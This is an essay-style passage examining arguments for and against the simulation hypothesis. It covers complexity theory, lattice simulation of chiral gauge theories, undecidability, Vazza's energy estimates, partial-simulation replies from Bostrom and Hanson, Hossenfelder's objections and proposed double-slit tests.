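In *Because you asked* (2017), Aaronson thought the paper a serious contribution to the study of the sign problem. He also listed four gaps between its theorem and the headlines, any one of which would mean that the headlines don't follow from the theorem.

The theorem covers only one method of classical simulation. Ringel and Kovrizhin call it "rather ill-defined" to look for an obstacle to classical simulation in general. Aaronson considers the general question "ridiculously hard" but well defined, because complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a precise way to ask whether any efficient classical algorithm exists.

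Another gap is that nobody has proved that quantum systems are hard for every classical algorithm to simulate. Most computer scientists believe they are, but a proof would also settle other famous problems. The probability that a quantum computer gives a certain answer is a sum over histories, with positive and negative terms. A classical computer that could count such histories quickly could find this probability by adding up the positive and negative terms separately and subtracting. A proof that classical computers can't keep up with quantum ones would therefore also prove that some counting problems have no fast classical solution. In the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 24 November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that we still don't know whether counting problems have fast classical solutions.

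Fortnow was responding to two proofs of a major related result, published that month, one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. They show that computing the permanent of a matrix, one of these counting problems, is hard for any calculation that uses only additions and multiplications. Ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, and Fortnow explains that the proofs give no technique for showing that the problem is hard for them too. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, also proved recently, rules out large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this does not affect the advantage quantum computers are expected to have in simulating physics.

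The best evidence that quantum computers have an advantage over classical ones is conditional. Quantum computers can produce random samples that no classical computer could efficiently produce with exactly the same probabilities, unless a large hierarchy of complexity classes collapses. It would collapse if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but the question was still open when he discussed it on 3 December 2026 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Widely held beliefs about hardness are sometimes wrong. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential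 time. He raised it to 96% after the result on the permanent.

Even if somebody proved that classical computers can't simulate our physics efficiently, the simulators could still use a quantum computer. Aaronson finds this the most obvious gap in the argument. A commenter on the 2017 post suggested that such a proof would at least rule out a purely classical simulation run by our own descendants, since they would live under our physics. Aaronson replied that our descendants could simulate us on quantum computers too.

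In the same exchange, Aaronson proposed a test that might work against simulators using classical computers. They might fake quantum mechanics by computing it approximately and only where someone is looking. This would be difficult if we built a large quantum computer and used it to factor a number far too large for any classical method. We could check the answer by multiplying the factors, so the simulators would have had to find them. That would take an enormous amount of computation if factoring is hard for classical computers. Success would be evidence against classical simulations with limited resources, but not against quantum ones.

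A classical computer could spend a trillion years simulating each second of our experience, and we would never notice. But running slowly helps little when the work grows exponentially with the number of particles. A trillion years per second is a slowdown of about 3 × 10¹⁹, or roughly 65 doublings. If each extra particle doubles the work, this slowdown allows for only about 65 extra particles. Simulating our physics on a classical computer would therefore require practically unlimited time. We can't exclude simulators who have that much time if their physics differs from ours, but for simulators who live under our laws, a quantum computer is a more convincing answer to the exponential growth.

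### The weak force and gravity

Another argument against the simulation hypothesis, used by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder among others, is that nobody has an algorithm for all of known physics. For a long time the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, was a good example of physics without one. It treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which makes its theory a chiral gauge theory. Wilson's method of removing the unwanted copies of fermions from a lattice mixes the two kinds of particle, which is acceptable for the strong force but not for the weak force. More refined methods keep them apart but leave a complex phase undetermined in the weight of each field configuration.

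That changed in late 2026, when *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) fixed the phase by comparing fermions on a series of ever finer lattices. The construction covers the whole Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (Witten, 2026) describes a variant that the physicist Hsu had found independently. The variant keeps the force fields on a lattice, fills in smooth values between the lattice points, and calculates the fermions' behaviour in continuous space. The unwanted copies never appear, because there are no fermions on the lattice.

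Witten concludes that a computer could carry this out in principle, but not in practice by Monte Carlo methods, because the weights aren't positive, which is again the sign problem. *Hamiltonian framework for Chiral Gauge Theories on a Disk Boundary* (2026) suggests that a quantum computer could avoid this problem, given a suitable formulation of the theory.

*Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026) uses tensor networks to carry out the first simulation of a standard test case, a simplified world with one dimension of space and one of time. Nobody can yet simulate the full Standard Model. But the missing algorithm is now mostly a problem of efficiency, and Aaronson's replies about quantum computers and patience apply to it.

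Physicists routinely simulate Einstein's theory of gravity on classical computers, for example to predict the signals from merging black holes. But they don't yet have a fully consistent quantum theory of gravity, as Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, so they have no complete theory to program. This gap in our knowledge gives no reason to think that the finished theory will be impossible to compute.

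### Undecidability

Faizal and colleagues argue that our physics cannot be fully computed. They describe a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They suggest that some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. A complete account of nature would then need a non-algorithmic part to determine the facts that the axioms can't prove. Any simulation is an algorithm and would lack this part, so they conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

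In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that a computer can run a program without proving every truth about it. Redden's example is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are enough to build a working computer inside the game, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. Yet a computer can work out the next step of any finite pattern by applying the rules.

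The reply also addresses the examples from physics that Faizal and colleagues cite. One is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum material, whether it is gapped. The proof concerns idealised materials of infinite size. A simulation of a finite piece of material only has to compute what the piece does next, which doesn't require deciding whether the infinite material is gapped.

Their use of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin has a separate flaw. Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove that any particular string of digits has a complexity above a certain limit. They take the theorem to mean that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable, but the statement that a number equals itself is easy to prove, however complex the number.

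The argument works only if getting from one moment to the next in nature requires solving an undecidable problem. Redden points out that nobody has shown any such process to be physically possible.

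## The cost of a simulation and the charge of pseudoscience

Even if a computer can reproduce our physics, the simulators need enough memory, energy and time to run the simulation. Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, estimated how much they would need if they lived under the same physics as we do. He concluded that they couldn't simulate the visible universe, or even the Earth alone.

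### Vazza's energy budget

The estimate starts from the holographic bound. Storing information takes energy, and a region with enough energy packed into it collapses into a black hole. A black hole holds roughly one bit for each Planck area of its surface (the square of the Planck length, about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres). The most information a region can hold therefore depends on its surface area and not on its volume. A stricter limit, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived, applies to anything less dense than a black hole:

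I = 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2).

Here I is the number of bits, E is the system's total energy including its mass, R is its radius, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For the Earth this gives 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits.

Erasing a bit also takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the computer's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza generously assumes a computer as cold as the cosmic microwave background, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Erasing each bit then takes about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ erg (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule).

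| What the simulators compute | Smallest scale | Bits | Energy to write them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ erg |
| Earth, neutrino resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg |

Simulating the visible universe would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times more energy than it contains. Simulating the Earth at full resolution would take the energy equivalent of the mass of about 140,000 suns, and Vazza expects each time step to require roughly that much again.

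In the last case, the simulators compute the Earth only as finely as our experiments can check. The most energetic cosmic rays probe smaller scales than anything else we observe, but only in the atmosphere. Vazza therefore uses neutrinos, which can travel through rock because they barely interact with matter. The most energetic neutrino detected so far had about 10¹⁷ eV, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm, or about a hundred-millionth of the width of a proton. Storage is no longer a problem at this resolution, since the Sun radiates the required energy in about two minutes and a black hole 1.3 nanometres in radius could hold the bits.

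The simulation would run too slowly. Light crosses 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so following such a neutrino takes about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps per second of our time. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. For the black hole, the limit is between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second, depending on its temperature. One simulated second would therefore take at least 1.3 million years and perhaps 100 million. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million, an error in converting seconds to years.) Adding processors doesn't help, because each one gets less of the energy and runs more slowly. Quantum computers are subject to the same limit.

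Slowness alone needn't stop the simulators, because we wouldn't notice it. The black hole would last at least 10³⁵ seconds by Vazza's figures, long enough to simulate a trillion years of our history. Energy is a more serious obstacle. If the computer erases every bit at every step, simulating one second takes about 10⁶⁷ erg, more than four times the energy in the mass of our Galaxy. But the minimum energy requirement applies only to erasing bits, and a reversible computer, which can run its calculations backwards, avoids most erasure. Vazza objects that some logical operations and all error correction are irreversible. He is right about error correction, but a computer can carry out any logical operation reversibly if it keeps the inputs.

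The number of bits is also doubtful. Bekenstein's formula gives the most information that a system of the Earth's size and energy could hold, and the Earth holds far less. The full-resolution figure works out to about 7 × 10²⁴ bits per atom, far more than describing a rock should require. Vazza accepts that fewer bits might be enough, and his earlier work described the large-scale evolution of the universe statistically with over 10¹⁰⁷ times fewer bits. But he thinks it implausible that a simulation without errors could reduce the number of bits by even several orders of magnitude.

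The neutrino argument also has a weak point, because neutrinos of 10¹⁷ eV almost never make it through the middle of the Earth, and the most energetic one detected arrived nearly horizontally. Neutrinos that do cross large parts of the planet have energies up to about 10¹⁵ eV. Using that energy in the calculation reduces the time needed to simulate one second to roughly 10,000 years. Vazza also considers simulators who can somehow move neutrinos accurately in steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured. Simulating a second would then take between a few minutes and a few hours, but the power needed would still rival that of galaxy cluster mergers or quasars.

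All this assumes that the simulators have our physics. To see what happens otherwise, Vazza generated a million imaginary universes, varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, across 20 orders of magnitude each. Some combinations allowed the low-resolution Earth to run in real time on the equivalent of a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. All of these combinations differed from our universe's by orders of magnitude. This result is hard to interpret because some of the constants, such as Boltzmann's, only convert between units. Vazza concedes that no test could settle the question if the simulators' laws are entirely different from ours. He compares us to creatures inside the video game *Pac-Man*, who could never work out that our universe has gravity.

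### Simulating only what people notice

Bostrom replies that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point", because simulators only need the world to look real from inside. He had written in a 2003 paper that they could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. In the same paper he estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, whereas Vazza's low-resolution Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations for a single second.

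Bostrom adds that the simulators' software could read the simulated brains to predict where people will turn their attention. If someone still noticed a mistake, the simulators could restart from a saved point.

Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown published a similar reply in 2026, in the same journal as Vazza's paper. In their own account of it, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they argue that simulators have to produce experiences, not physics, so an electron only has to emit a photon when an experimenter checks. They cite research suggesting that people use only about 10 bits per second of what their senses take in. That figure understates the work, because a simulated person can attend to any part of a scene at any time and the simulators have to be ready to supply it. The same research implies a sensory input of about a billion bits per second per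 person, or roughly 10¹⁹ bits per second for eight billion people, which is still tiny compared with Vazza's numbers. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that borrows ideas from biology, also proposes computing events only as observers need them.

Vazza had anticipated this reply. He thinks a shared, consistent world quickly becomes as demanding to simulate as his low-resolution Earth once its inhabitants do experiments. Edge and Brown rightly object that he asserts this without showing it. But they don't calculate the resources needed to keep everyone's observations consistent either, and without that calculation nobody knows how little a partial simulation could require. In a Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) stood by his result and said he had tested the versions that physics can test.

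The line he draws between those versions and the rest is hard to defend. He lets the simulators invent data for astronomers and cosmologists with "modest" extra resources, but requires them to simulate neutrinos all the way through the Earth. A neutrino telescope records flashes of light in ice or water, and simulators who can fake an image of a galaxy can also fake a flash. They would have to get the number of flashes from each direction right, but for that they need only the Earth's density and the probability that a neutrino interacts. Physicists who simulate neutrino telescopes already work this way, following each neutrino along a line and choosing at random where it interacts, without dividing the planet into cells of 10⁻²¹ cm.

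Bostrom's reply is therefore the best answer to Vazza's energy budget, but it also makes the hypothesis hardest to test by experiment. If simulators can change any reading, the hypothesis fits a telescope that detects the expected neutrinos and equally one that detects none. It makes no prediction about neutrinos that physics without simulators doesn't make. The part that remains testable is mostly Bostrom's indirect evidence about how long civilisations last and what they choose to do. Partial simulations were in his argument from the beginning, so his reply isn't a retreat.

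### Hossenfelder's case

Sabine Hossenfelder has argued for years that the simulation hypothesis isn't science. On her blog, Backreaction (2017), she wrote that "the programmer did it" is "not even pseudoscience" and is "just words". She set out the argument more fully in a video whose transcript appeared on Big Think, Hossenfelder (2021), and in her 2022 book *Existential Physics*, which Literary Hub excerpted. It annoys her that the hypothesis's supporters make a bold claim about the laws of nature and ignore what physicists know about those laws. She doesn't claim that the hypothesis is false, and she sees no reason why a computer couldn't simulate a conscious mind.

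She argues that if we are simulated, some algorithm reproduces everything that general relativity and the Standard Model predict, but nobody has such an algorithm. Physicists have approximations, but she says we could tell if nature used one, because the known methods usually break the symmetries of Einstein's theories. In the book she adds that the simulators' own physics makes no difference to this problem, and that anyone who knew the algorithm would have found a theory of everything.

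Part of this is out of date, since physicists now have a construction for the Standard Model on a lattice, though not for quantum gravity. We could also detect an approximation only if it were coarse enough, as with the lattice spacings that cosmic-ray observations rule out. If physicists find a theory of everything they can calculate with, they will have the algorithm she asks for, so its absence shows that physics is unfinished. Partial simulations avoid the objection almost completely, because they only have to match the measurements people make.

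They face Hossenfelder's other objection, though, which is that Bostrom assumes simulators can ignore the parts of the world where no one is looking and fill them in when someone does. It is hard to see what program could recognise conscious beings, work out what they intend to examine, and supply the details without ever contradicting itself. Backreaction argues that if the programmer can predict what the simulated people will investigate, there's no point in running the simulation. If the programmer can't, it's unclear where consistent data would come from in time.

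The economist Robin Hanson answered the 2017 post in *Reversible Simulations*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the simulators control every instrument, recording and computer in the simulated world, so they can change a result after the fact and don't need to predict anything. With a reversible computer, they need few extra resources to wait until a simulated physicist reports an anomaly, or even until a journal accepts the paper, and then run the simulation back, add more detail and try again.

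This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it doesn't make the simulators' work easy. Hanson acknowledges that they might have to understand the physics as well as the physicists inside do. In the worst case, the inhabitants do enormous calculations that have no shortcut, and the simulators have to fake the answers, alter people's thoughts or end the simulation. Bitcoin mining is a real example. In 2025 miners made around 10²¹ guesses per second at a numerical puzzle, and anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly. Simulators without a shortcut would have to make the guesses themselves or tamper with the checks.

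Hossenfelder supports her point about missing detail with climate models. These can't resolve anything smaller than about 10 kilometres, yet small-scale weather affects large-scale weather, so modellers have to substitute something for what they leave out. They get it approximately right only because they can compare the results with the real climate, and she says a simulator has nothing to compare with. This isn't true of the simulators in Bostrom's argument, who are studying their own past and can observe a world much like ours. Simulators of an invented world have no original to match, but they still have to make the scales agree with one another. If we calculate how a liquid flows from the behaviour of its molecules and then measure the flow, the two should match, and it's fair to ask how a program that leaves out the molecules would ensure this everywhere.

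One could shrink the simulation further, to a single person's experiences. SelfAwarePatterns' *The right reason to doubt the simulation hypothesis* (2021) points out that none of Hossenfelder's objections apply to a sufficiently limited simulation. It suggests a simpler reason for doubt: we have no evidence for any simulation, and a world without one is the simpler explanation. Backreaction had already argued that single-brain simulations can't support Bostrom's argument, which needs simulated minds to vastly outnumber others. Anyone who wanted that many minds would save effort by putting them in a shared world, where they would start doing science. But if faking companions for one person takes little enough computation, many tiny simulations could supply the minds just as well.

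Hossenfelder also doubted in 2017 that artificial minds would be easier to copy than human brains. Hanson saw no reason for this doubt, since factories copy almost anything that has a concise design. His point holds for software, because one file can run on thousands of machines at once, though we don't know whether any software is conscious.

Hossenfelder concludes that people who believe the hypothesis have to take it on faith. She compares it to the story of Jesus healing the blind, which she considers religious because it doesn't explain how the healing works, not because healing the blind is impossible. This is fair to people who say only that we are probably simulated. It's less fair to Bostrom, who argues that one of three possibilities is true but doesn't claim to know which. He does need convincing simulations to be feasible, though, and he supports that largely by pointing to progress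 in computer graphics and the fact that dreams fool us. But a dream only has to convince one sleeping person for a few minutes, while a simulation would have to give thousands of laboratories the same mass for the electron. Switching to partial simulation answers most of Hossenfelder's objections about relativity and missing algorithms, but its proponents would still have to explain how the simulation fills in the missing parts, as she demands.

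### Testing on-demand rendering

In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) have tried to derive a prediction from the way a simulation might fill in details. They assume that simulators save computation as video games do, by working out details only when they become available to a conscious player. They don't count a detector inside the simulation as a player.

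Campbell and colleagues propose to test this with the double-slit experiment. When physicists send particles one at a time through two slits, the dots they leave on a screen gradually form stripes. If a detector registers which slit each particle goes through, the stripes disappear. According to ordinary quantum mechanics, the particle's interaction with the detector is enough to remove them, whether or not anybody reads the result. Campbell and colleagues predict that the stripes will survive if the detectors are on but nothing records their output. In another version, the experimenters save the slit data and the screen data on separate USB drives, destroy half of the slit drives at random, and only then look at the screen data. The prediction holds if stripes appear only where the matching slit drive has been destroyed.

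There is already good reason to expect failure. A contributor to the Physics Forums thread *Variations of the Double Slit?* notes that physicists have marked which slit particles went through without recording the result, and have seen no interference stripes.

A more elaborate proposal uses the quantum eraser, an experiment with linked pairs of photons. One photon hits the screen at position x. Its partner later reaches a set of mirrors that, at random, either preserve or erase the information about the slit. Campbell and colleagues calculate the probability that the information survives as

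1 ÷ (1 + 2cos²(πx/a)),

where a is the distance between stripes. This is 1 in the middle of a dark stripe and 1/3 in the middle of a bright one, so the first photon would help predict what happens to the second. Ordinary quantum mechanics gives ½ everywhere. The photons whose information is erased form two groups, and the bright stripes of one group fall on the dark stripes of the other, so together they show no stripes at all. Gidney (2016), a blog post on common misunderstandings of this experiment, describes the stripes as hidden patterns that come out only with the help of measurements on the partners. The formula treats the two groups as if they formed a single set of stripes.

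In another version, the experimenter sees where the first photon landed before deciding whether to keep the slit information. The paper says the only possible outcomes are "discontinuities in the rendering of reality, or paradoxes". If no result could count against the hypothesis, the experiment isn't a test of it. Even the clearest success in the simpler versions would show only that observers affect quantum events in a way physicists don't expect, which needn't involve a computer.

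In August 2024 the Center for Unification of Consciousness and Science announced in a press release, *New quantum experiments to test simulation hypothesis and its connection to consciousness* (2024), that two teams were carrying out the first experiment, one at California State Polytechnic University in Pomona and the other at a Canadian university that wished to remain anonymous. Felton reported the plans sceptically in *Controversial Physicists Say They Are About To Test Whether We're Living In A Simulation* (2024). Neither team appears to have published results by December 2026.

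### Whether a decisive test would be dangerous

Preston Greene warns that simulators might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants find them out, but his warning applies only to experimental evidence. Bostrom agrees with the warning and explains that philosophical arguments are safe because people in unsimulated civilisations would come up with them too, so thinking about the question doesn't make a simulation less realistic. He compares trying to hack the simulation to trying to set off a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could.

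The psychiatrist Scott Alexander is less worried. In Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), he argues that anyone who simulates civilisations must expect their inhabitants to start wondering about simulations, just as they develop science and religion. He sees more risk in our running simulations of our own, which might overload the simulators' computer, but he thinks that problem can wait until we have superintelligent advisers.

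Alexander's argument covers people who ask whether they live in a simulation, while Greene is concerned with people who discover that they do. We could discover this only if the simulators left a trace and then failed to deal with it. If they can rewind the simulation, as Hanson describes, they could remove the trace and let the experiment find nothing, which would keep their study going. The danger Greene describes therefore comes mainly from simulators who can't or don't intervene, who are also the ones a physical test is most likely to detect.
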